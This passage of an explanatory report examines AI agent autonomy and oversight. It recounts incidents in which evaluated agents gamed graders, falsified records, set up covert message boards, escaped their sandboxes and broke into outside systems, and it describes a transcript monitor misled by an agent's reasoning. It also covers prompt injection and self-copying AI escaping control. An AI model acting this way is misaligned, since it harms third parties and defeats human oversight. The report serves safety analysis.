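In every row, the reviewer makes 96 checks a day and has no time for anything else. The rows differ only in how much work happens between checks. A company that wants the same reviewer to oversee more work has to lengthen the interval between checks or shorten each check.

OpenAI's researchers have other things to do. At 5.7 agent-workdays, each of them has about 46 agent-hours to supervise per day. A researcher who spends two hours on five-minute checks can make 24, which leaves nearly two hours of agent work for each check. (The interval by the clock could be shorter, since several subagents may be working on the same job.)

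The table overstates how much work gets done at long intervals, because a reviewer has more to read after two hours than after five minutes. Suppose a check takes three minutes plus a tenth of the time the agent has worked. Lengthening the interval from 25 minutes to 115 then raises the day's work from 36 agent-hours to 63, instead of from 40 to 184. The total stays below 80 agent-hours however long the interval is. The limit disappears only if checking a big job takes almost no longer than checking a small one. Automated tests can achieve that for some code, but someone still has to read a research report.

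Reviewers can also check less carefully. Halving the length of each check roughly doubles the number of agents one person can oversee, and everything will still be recorded as approved by a person. This is cheaper than hiring a second reviewer, at least until a missed error causes a loss. A competitor that checks less often or more quickly will have lower costs per job, so a careful company has a reason to relax its own checks even if its managers would prefer not to.

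Some developers no longer expect a person to look at most of the work. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes setups in which software continuously assigns agents jobs from a backlog, and a person steps in only when something fails. Osmani calls this "management by exception".

Anthropic supervises its internal agents in much the same way. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the company's figures for August 2026, when its agents made more than a billion decisions. Reviewing them all at five seconds each would have taken more than 8,000 people working full time. Instead, an automatic monitor checked actions before they happened and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examined completed work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which the 50 or so with the highest priority went to a person.

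Fifty transcripts a week are few enough for people to read carefully, but they are only about one in 2,000 of those flagged, so the arrangement depends on the automatic systems ranking the transcripts well. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely do anything dangerous, or that the monitor misses some of the dangerous things they do.

### What holds delegation back

Many people prefer to supervise agents closely. Even Claude Code's most experienced users did not use full automatic approval in more than half of their sessions. About two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI ran one agent at a time. The investor Tunguz cites a Stack Overflow survey in which 84% of developers used AI tools but only 29% trusted them, and 66% complained of code that was almost right. The survey covers AI tools in general, but such code is a particular problem for delegation because someone has to find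 the errors in code they did not write.

Failed work also uses up the time that delegation saves. OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Mathematics is easier to check than most work, and OpenAI had released formal versions of many of the proofs. A company that uses agents to write contracts or market analyses may take longer to find the agents' mistakes.

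Speeding up one task doesn't always produce more finished work. Johnston and colleagues cite research by Demirer and colleagues in which large gains on individual tasks carried over only partly to final output, because people still had to do the later steps. If agents write code twice as fast but the same two engineers must approve each release, the extra code waits for approval. Some companies will respond by redesigning the process, which takes time, and others will decide they don't need more agents.

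Cost also limits delegation, especially for long tasks. The October median of $2,400 a day is about $600,000 over 250 working days. A leading AI company may find that worthwhile when its researchers are scarce and it owns the models. Most employers would pay list prices for work whose value is harder to measure. Interest is still wide. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of 1,993 respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, though they caution that such surveys are prone to conflicts of interest and hype. An experiment may also involve very little work.

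Security gives companies another reason to keep a person involved. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents. Several involved prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In 2025, researchers showed that attackers could use this method to extract data from services connected to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. Giving an agent access to a company's email makes it more useful, but it also increases the damage an attacker can do by taking control of the agent.

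It is often unclear who would be responsible for that damage. A business that builds an agent on someone else's platform cannot inspect the underlying model, and the platform's developer cannot foresee every use. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms often make customers responsible for safeguards and for telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Other companies may also object to agents. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent when it visited Amazon's site. Buyers also have little evidence for judging the risk, since 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests and 23 had no information about outside testing.

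## What goes wrong when agents run for long without supervision?

Companies have reasons to check their agents less often, but mistakes then have more time to do damage. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one out of every thousand actions, and everything it does afterwards builds on that mistake until a person checks the work and fixes it. With a check after every 10 actions, about 0.5% of the agent's actions are mistaken or rest on a mistake. At the same error rate, the share rises to about 5% with a check after every 100 actions, and to about 37% with a check after every 1,000.

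Real agents repair many of their own errors, so these figures are somewhat pessimistic. But some actions can't be undone, even if a later check catches them. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a run of 1,000 actions would include about eight.

Long jobs also require wider access. An agent that works overnight needs its passwords in advance because nobody is there to provide them when it needs them. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* gives the example of an agent with access to a bank account, which lets it buy things for its user but also empty the account. The record of a long run can also contain millions of tokens, so the reviewer has to rely on a summary or on another AI system.

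### The case against fully autonomous agents

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, wrote that paper in February 2025. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance, and argue that nobody should develop one.

Mitchell and colleagues considered 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and efficiency, and asked what happens to each as people give up control. Some problems come from the language model itself and exist at every level of autonomy. A chatbot can produce a convincing falsehood, for example, but in an agent the same falsehood can determine which tool it uses and the actions that follow. Risks to privacy, security and safety rise with autonomy. Efficiency can rise or fall, because an agent can save time but can also make errors that take a long time to fix.

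Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error. The researchers found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and concluded that semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

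The benefits of autonomy are clearer now than they were then. Approving every action can use up the time that delegation saves, and the agent that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem worked for 11 days with little guidance. OpenAI argues that automated researchers could help with alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and build defences against dangerous agents. But these benefits come mostly from letting agents work unsupervised for long periods, and they don't require agents that can exceed their constraints. For example, an agent can formalize a theorem without access to anyone's email if it has a proof checker and plenty of time.

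A practical weakness of the proposal is that it depends on the constraints holding. Codex and Claude Code write and run new code all day, within limits set by people. If an agent gets around those limits, it becomes a fully autonomous agent by the paper's definition, even though nobody decided to build one. This happened at OpenAI in July 2026, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face.

### The Hugging Face incident

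OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a secret string called a flag. Under the instructions, any other method would count as a failure. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, and many ran for days. Each was supposed to work alone and without internet access in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer.

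Some of the tasks were probably impossible, since 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on this improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

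The agents also used the package service to reach the internet. Between 10 and 13 July, they entered Hugging Face's systems by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the company's software and using login credentials that people had accidentally made public. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, accessed a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

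*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

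Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the grader worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check, so the agents could have received full marks without the attack by submitting the flags they already had.

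### Eleven days before anyone stopped them

The main message board appeared on 8 July. Hugging Face shut the agents out of its systems on 13 July, and OpenAI began to uncover what was happening on 19 July, after a security alert. By then, some agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster on OpenAI's internal network.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach, and tried to break through to the internet. Four days later, another agent left a note asking others for a missing file. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the package service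 as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and resumed testing.

People had therefore looked at the agents' activity several times without understanding how serious it was. A human check reduces risk only if the person recognises the problem and has the authority to stop the work.

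Automatic monitoring might have helped. OpenAI had programs that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI improved the monitors with hindsight from this incident.

The technical report also provides the most direct evidence on long runs. OpenAI had given its agents different limits on how much they could reason, some far beyond those in its public products. Agents that were allowed to reason more were more likely to use the message board. But an agent that works for longer also has more chances to find the board, so this doesn't necessarily mean that an agent's conduct gets worse with time.

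Wijk and colleagues had about 1.2 million message-board entries and 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even at one million tokens per transcript, one person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to finish the transcripts. They therefore used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to review the records. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from their report. For these reasons, the counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the explanations of why agents acted as they did.

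### Rogue agents, or an assigned goal pursued too far?

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes agents that escaped OpenAI's control. There is good evidence for calling them rogue. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the task, and one noted that the user had authorised only the test target. A few withdrew, but most carried on. A scan of the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none of them did. Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help others, which is hard to describe as pursuing the assigned task.

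OpenAI first said that the models had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues' findings about the agents' motives mostly support this. An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, and found that 97 were trying to get access to the grader or information about it. Many agents tried to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small successful tests of this. The agents' aim was to fool the grader, and they rarely reasoned about hiding from people.

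The agents still observed some limits. One had a key that could have deleted servers Hugging Face was using, but it did not delete them because of the ethical risk. When another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a dataset, a third refused, calling it social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access).

The evidence suggests that the agents were more likely pursuing their assigned goal too far than pursuing a new goal of their own. This is still worrying because the instructions had ruled out other methods, and the agents recognized that they were breaking them. The agents may have helped one another because OpenAI trains its models to cooperate in some settings, but the investigators did not test this. For the company under attack, the agents' goal matters mainly after the break-in. An agent pursuing a test score has less reason than a saboteur to destroy things,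 but it can still steal credentials and private data along the way.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and it later found a fourth. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Each agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

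| Model | What it did | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and extracted credentials and data | No. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | No. It kept describing the internet as a simulation |
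| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, when it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet examined this case in depth |

The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic at first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. It revised that view in September and now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic found no sign that the agents had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done.

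Experiments on the Mythos 5 run show how the model's judgment changed during a long task. Researchers showed new copies of the model each tool result from the run separately and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies said yes for 79% of the results, while the original agent had clearly recognised evidence of the real internet for only 1% of its actions. The researchers also paused the run at different points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. It acknowledged this in up to 88% of its answers soon after it chose its plan, but in only about 15% by action 250. The figure later fell almost to zero after the scaffold first condensed the agent's context, then rose to about 40% after the second time.

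Reminders also became less effective within a few turns. When Mythos 5 was about to take a harmful action and researchers reminded it to stay within the systems named in its task, it stopped 90% of the time. When three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action, it stopped only 40% of the time. Three turns can take less than a minute, so checking an agent every hour instead of every ten hours would not solve this problem. A scaffold that blocks forbidden actions would be more dependable than an instruction at the start of the run.

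The agent's reasoning can also mislead its supervisors. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reviews transcripts afterward, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left its actions, the rate rose to about 50%. The monitor had accepted the agent's repeated statements that it was in a simulation.

The internal research model stopped partly by luck. When Anthropic reran the task from points in the transcript, the model continued its attack in most reruns. These findings come from Anthropic itself, which has agreed to let METR investigate the incidents independently.

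### How much was the tests' fault?

Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet. In its own tests, OpenAI instructed models to hack software, gave them tasks that were probably impossible and used weaker safeguards than customers get. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and scaffold could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would break into another company.

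But faulty tests explain the agents' opportunity better than their actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions, across all the major AI companies.

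The behaviour also occurs outside hacking tasks. Anthropic simulated software and data engineering jobs that an agent could not finish without crossing the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. In a simulated capture-the-flag exercise, the two newer models still each took a severely harmful action in about a third of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Whenever the newer models did so, they had written that they thought the environment was fake, which it was.

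Impossible tasks are common outside tests. OpenAI's earliest warning sign came from a spreadsheet task with links the agent couldn't open, and office workers often encounter missing files and expired passwords. An agent that keeps going for two days has much longer to find a way round such a problem than one that gives up after ten minutes and reports it. The persistence that makes agents useful for long tasks is therefore also a source of risk. OpenAI says it is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken.

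### OpenAI's pause in training

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's largest planned training run remained on hold after those two weeks. The company also began to require automatic monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that work uses.

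OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the monitor detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An incident that the monitor detects should therefore last about an hour before someone stops it, instead of 11 days.

On 7 August, OpenAI placed further restrictions on Astra, a model then in development, because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. But the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall, according to OpenAI. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by about 2%.

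This one week at one company suggests that restricting a single model may do little to slow a developer's research, though it can't show what a longer restriction would do. Such a restriction could still reduce risk if the computing power goes to less dangerous models instead. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released before Astra, was capable enough to take part in the Hugging Face attack. A limit on total computing power would prevent this substitution, but it could also restrict safety work. Most of the computing power OpenAI used for Astra-class reinforcement learning between 20 July and 6 August went to testing its new safety and security measures.

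## Why might ecological competition among AI systems depend on autonomy?

When OpenAI restricted Astra in August 2026, people at the company decided to move most of the freed computing power to its other models. The theory of ecological competition describes what would happen if AI systems' own actions determined how resources were divided, so that the systems best at gaining resources and copying themselves became more common.

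Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, trace the idea to the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, that machines would one day rule the world. Many early versions assumed evolution always leads to greater intelligence. More recent ones start from the conditions under which selection occurs.

### Three conditions for selection

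In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ.
- Inheritance: offspring tend to resemble their parents.
- Differences in fitness: some variants leave more offspring than others.

If any of these conditions is missing, selection has no lasting effect. A company that runs 1,000 identical copies of an agent has nothing to select from. If its agents differ but each new one gets random settings, the successful agents pass nothing on. And if every agent leaves exactly one successor, the mix of agents stays the same however much they differ. None of the conditions requires genes or living things, so they can apply to languages, companies and software.

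### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions don't show how much a population changes. An equation that George Price first published in 1970 does. In the form that Gardner (2020) uses in *Price's equation made clear*, it is:

ΔE(z) = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

- z is the value of some trait in a parent, such as how often an agent asks for approval. E(z) is the average across all parents, and ΔE(z) is the change in that average from one generation to the next.
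- w is the parent's relative fitness: its offspring's share of the next generation divided by its own share of this one. The average of w is always 1.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if parents with more of the trait leave more offspring, and negative if they leave fewer. This term measures selection.
- Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and its offspring's. E(wΔz) is the average of these differences, with more weight on parents that leave more offspring. This term measures transmission, which covers every change that selection doesn't explain.

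Suppose a company runs two versions of an agent in equal numbers. The cautious version asks for approval before 40% of its actions and the bold version before 20%, so the average is 30%. The company prefers the bold version because it is faster, and makes 60% of the next generation bold. The bold version's w is then 60/50, or 1.2, and the cautious version's is 40/50, or 0.8. The average of w times z is 28, down from the old average of 30, so the selection term is −2 percentage points. But the company also retrains every new copy to ask 5 percentage points more often than its parent, so the transmission term is +5. The average rises to 33%, even though selection favoured agents that ask less often.

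People can therefore influence a population of AI systems by choosing which systems to copy and by changing what the copies are like. In biology, most changes between parent and offspring are small and undirected. In AI, whoever designs the successors can make them very different from their predecessors.

The equation follows from its definitions. The new average is E(w(z + Δz)), because each parent counts in proportion to its number of offspring. Subtracting the old average leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz). Since the average of w is 1, the first two terms equal E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the covariance of w and z.

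Price also showed that the selection term equals a slope multiplied by a variance. The slope measures how steeply fitness rises with the trait, and the variance measures how much individuals differ in the trait. The term is therefore zero if all individuals have the same trait value or if the trait has no connection with fitness. If offspring don't resemble their parents at all, the transmission term cancels out the effect of selection.

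The equation is true by definition, so it can't predict which AI systems will spread until someone measures w or explains what determines it. Gardner reports that critics compare it to the footballer's joke that a team wins "by scoring more goals than the other team", and replies that this is useful to anyone who doesn't yet know the aim of the game. For AI, the equation identifies what to measure but provides no evidence that the result will be dangerous.

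### Hendrycks's argument that AI meets the conditions

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development meets all three conditions.

AI systems will vary because many are likely to exist side by side, and an army, a company and a private user want different things from them. Inheritance (which Hendrycks calls retention) occurs when developers modify an earlier version, when one system imitates another, or when AI systems help to design and train their successors. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they usually reuse earlier data and designs. Hendrycks points out that the Price equation requires only some similarity between one version and the next, not exact copying.

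Some AI systems have higher fitness than others because people adopt them more. A system can spread because it is useful or merely seems useful. It can also last longer because its owner finds it inconvenient to switch off.

Hendrycks illustrates selection outside biology with web browsers. Chrome attracted users with features such as tabs and pop-up blocking. Internet Explorer benefited from Microsoft's monopoly, but people abandoned it as it became slow and incompatible with many sites. Microsoft released Internet Explorer's final version in 2022 and moved to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. Browsers varied, inherited features and spread at different rates, even though no browser acted to ensure its own survival.

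AI development clearly seems to meet the conditions for natural selection, but so do many harmless things. Hendrycks's own examples include car designs, languages and musical genres. He doesn't claim that all of these are dangerous, and notes that car designs are not agents and that political parties can't exist without people. AI agents might differ from both. Whether selection leads to danger therefore depends heavily on how much AI systems can do for themselves.

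In Hendrycks's hypothetical scenario, AI systems gain autonomy gradually. People check an AI system's work carefully at first, then stop after months in which it needed no correction. Competition leads companies to give their systems vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and control over other AI systems. Eventually AI systems develop their own successors, and people lose influence over what the next generation is like.

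Companies could plausibly take the early steps for commercial reasons, since careful checking limits how many agents one person can supervise. The last step is less likely to follow automatically, because a company can delegate nearly all of its work and still decide which agents to copy.

### Products, assistants and rivals

The table separates three situations in which selection can occur.

| Situation | Who acts | Who controls the resources | Who decides what to copy |
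|---|---|---|---|
| People choose among passive products, such as browsers | People | People | People |
| People choose among agents that act for them | Agents | People | People |
| Agents gain resources and decide their own copying | Agents | Agents | Agents |

A passive product spreads if people like it or if its maker sells it well. An agent that works for people has more influence over whether it spreads. An employer may buy ten more copies of a sales agent because it wins more orders, or because it hides its mistakes. The longer such an agent works between checks, the more its results depend on its own choices. But someone still has to pay for the extra copies, and the companies that sell agents, rather than the agents themselves, compete for that money.

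Only agents that control their own resources and copying are in ecological competition in the full sense. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes a simulation where this happened, called Tierra, in which small programs copy themselves and compete for a computer's memory and processing time. Over many generations, parasites and arms races evolved among the programs with nobody choosing the winners, though the programs stayed inside a sandbox. They were far simpler than a language model, so a system doesn't need a long time horizon to compete in this way.

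Ecological competition also requires a limit on resources. If one kind of agent triples in number while another doubles, the slower kind loses share but still grows. It starts to shrink only when there is not enough computing power or money for both. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of a paper on evolvable AI, warns that AI systems and people share resources, so an efficient self-copying system would eventually take some that people need to survive. This assumes that nobody limits the system's growth first.

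### Domesticated and feral AI

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that this alone is little guide to how AI will behave. They use philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most clearly Darwinian cases, variation comes mostly in small steps and passes from parent to offspring. AI developers can make large, deliberate changes, and they borrow ideas from competitors, so a new model may have many "parents". Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people choose which systems to develop and release.

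They therefore classify AI by who controls its reproduction, the test biologists commonly use to identify domesticated animals. AI is domesticated if people control its copying, and feral if it reproduces and competes without human supervision. As with animals, there are cases in between: house cats live with people, but most choose their own mates. By this test GPT-4 was domesticated, because it did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself and competing in the wild.

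Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. An army could select the systems that are best at killing, and they would still be domesticated because the army controlled their copying. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. A sufficiently intelligent feral system, one that had escaped human control, could also plan its successors instead of evolving blindly.

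Hendrycks sees little value in distinguishing human choice from natural selection. He counts nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection because a developer who must release the most competitive model or lose the market has little real choice. This describes the pressure on developers fairly, but as long as copying requires a human decision, a new law or a change in what customers want can alter the outcome. If agents copy themselves, there is no such decision to influence. Boudry and Friederich also think the distinction affects whether selection favours selfish traits, which is a separate dispute.

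Evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction in the paper that HUN-REN announced. According to The Living Library's summary, *Evolvable AI*, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction in "breeder" scenarios, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises from open environments. Their disagreement with Boudry is partly about AI models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues think that so many people copying and selecting models looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that thousands of medieval farmers still domesticated crops without any central plan.

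Boudry is right that selection by many breeders is still breeding, but thousands of breeders are harder to supervise than one. If one of them mistakenly lets an agent copy itself freely, the others may be unable to regain control of it, however careful they are.

### When AI systems design their successors

People can lose control of what new AI systems are like while keeping control of which ones run. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this situation. Each AI system designs its successors, and people decide how much computing power those successors get. That allocation is the system's fitness. OpenAI's decision about Astra changed fitness in roughly this sense, although OpenAI's staff, not Astra, were in charge of designing the systems that followed.

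Fitness doesn't have to rise in Harris's model. If every system designs successors worse than itself, people have nothing better to choose. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. The second condition prevents redesign from eliminating all the good designs.

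The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system, works somewhat like this. Its coding agents modify their own code, and their scores on programming tests largely determine which of them produce successors. Müller and colleagues see the system as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry classes it as domesticated because people chose the tests, and that is correct if domestication is defined by who controls reproduction.

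Self-design could make evolution much faster. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three mathematical models of a population whose environment has changed. In the Darwinian model, behaviour is fixed at birth, and the population adapts only as better-suited individuals multiply, which can take arbitrarily long if they are rare at first. In the Lamarckian model, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In the agent-directed model, each individual also creates several variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best.

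When learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution needs the fewest generations and Darwinian evolution needs the most. Testing more variants always helps, but with diminishing returns. At best, the gain grows with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 100 variants to 1,000 adds about as much as going from 10 to 100. If the agent tests variants against the wrong goal, testing more of them makes it reach the wrong behaviour faster.

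Lo and Zhao credit Farmer and Belin, who wrote in 1991 that people could lose control over the evolution of artificial organisms to the organisms themselves. By the domestication test, this would happen only when the organisms also controlled which designs were run.

### Which powers would an agent need?

To compete for itself, an agent would need four powers that ordinary descriptions of autonomy often run together.

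- Acting. The agent's own choices must affect how well it does. Agents that work for long periods without supervision already have this power to some degree.
- Holding resources. The agent must control money, computing time or access to accounts. An agent that spends its employer's budget doesn't really hold it, because the employer can take the budget away. An agent that pays for servers from an account nobody else can use does.
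- Copying. The agent must be able to start another working version that inherits its traits. If the agent runs on a company's model over the internet, it might copy its instructions and notes, but the company could still cut off the copy. An agent with its own copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) would need only a suitable computer.
- Resisting or escaping replacement. If people can easily find and stop every copy, they still decide which agents last. An agent could escape by running where nobody is looking. It could also become hard to replace without doing anything to resist, because its users have come to depend on it.

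An agent may be rated highly autonomous only because it can act on its own. Even at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user can still switch the agent off, and the agent might own nothing and be unable to copy itself. Starting a subagent doesn't necessarily count as copying itself, because the subagent may disappear when the job ends and leave no lasting successor.

Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators will struggle to use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems without measurable thresholds. The four powers could be a starting point for these thresholds, but an agent can have more or less of each. For example, an agent with a company card and a $500 limit has a little control over resources.

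### How fast could a variant spread?

Suppose agents copy themselves, and variant A leaves 10% more copies per cycle than variant B. A starts with 1% of the population. These numbers are hypothetical.

The ratio of A to B starts at 1 to 99, and each cycle multiplies it by 1.1. A makes up half of the population when the ratio reaches 1 to 1. This takes n cycles, where 1.1ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48. Harris's formula gives the same result. In that formula, a variant's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by the population's average fitness.

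| Copying cycles | A's share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 24 | 9% |
| 48 | about 50% |
| 72 | 91% |
| 96 | 99% |

Someone who checked after ten cycles might easily dismiss A as rare. If A began as one agent in a million, it would need about 145 cycles to make up half of all agents, only three times as many as it needs when it starts at 1%.

Now suppose people check the population every k cycles and remove some of A's copies but none of B's. With a copying advantage of s, the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of (1 + s)ᵏ between checks. To bring it back to where it was, the check must leave only a fraction (1 + s)⁻ᵏ of A's copies. It must therefore remove 1 − (1 + s)⁻ᵏ of them. With s at 0.1, this gives:

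| Cycles between checks | Share of A's copies that each check must remove |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 24 | 90% |
| 48 | 99% |

Ten checks that each remove 9% of A's copies have the same combined effect as one that removes 61%, so frequent checks can work even if each one misses most of the copies. A check that finds half of them would keep A from gaining ground if it came every seven cycles, but not if it came every eight.

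Selection depends on the number of copying cycles, not the number of hours an agent works. Hendrycks makes the same point about generations. A long unsupervised interval therefore matters for selection when many copying cycles fit inside it. If a company replaces its agents once a month, 48 cycles take four years, and a daily check comes about 30 times per cycle. If agents copy themselves every hour, 48 cycles take two days, and a daily check must remove 90% of A's copies. An agent that works alone for 11 days without copying itself completes no cycles. Longer tasks could even slow selection down if agents were copied only when they finished a job.

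Checks also affect which variants spread. Suppose some of A's copies are harder to detect, and each check removes 20% of these but 61% of the ordinary copies. The ratio of hard-to-detect copies to ordinary ones then roughly doubles at every check, because 80% of the hard-to-detect copies survive and only 39% of the ordinary ones do. HUN-REN describes this as a general problem, in which any imperfect control over reproduction favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

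The example assumes a large population and a constant advantage. In a small population, A could disappear by chance before it spread. The advantage could also shrink as A became common, for instance if its copies competed for the same few servers.

### Is autonomy enough, and is it necessary?

Ecological competition depends on autonomy partly by definition, because the term means rivalry among systems that act for themselves. The more useful question is whether people make such competition more likely by letting agents work unsupervised for longer, which is the main form of autonomy they now give them.

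An agent that never makes a copy or leaves a successor doesn't evolve, however long it runs and however much it learns. But a group of such agents can still change. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that natural selection can work through differences in how long things last. If a company has 50 cautious agents and 50 bold ones and keeps shutting down the cautious ones, the group becomes bolder even though no agent has reproduced. However, this sorting can only favour traits already present. To build up new ones over many generations, the group needs new variants that inherit traits from the survivors.

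Market selection, by contrast, needs hardly any autonomy. Web browsers have been subject to it, and a chatbot that only answers questions can also gain or lose customers. Boudry and Friederich point out that many markets meet Lewontin's conditions, with consumers doing much of the selecting. The fact that some AI products are displacing others is therefore not evidence that AI systems are competing on their own behalf.

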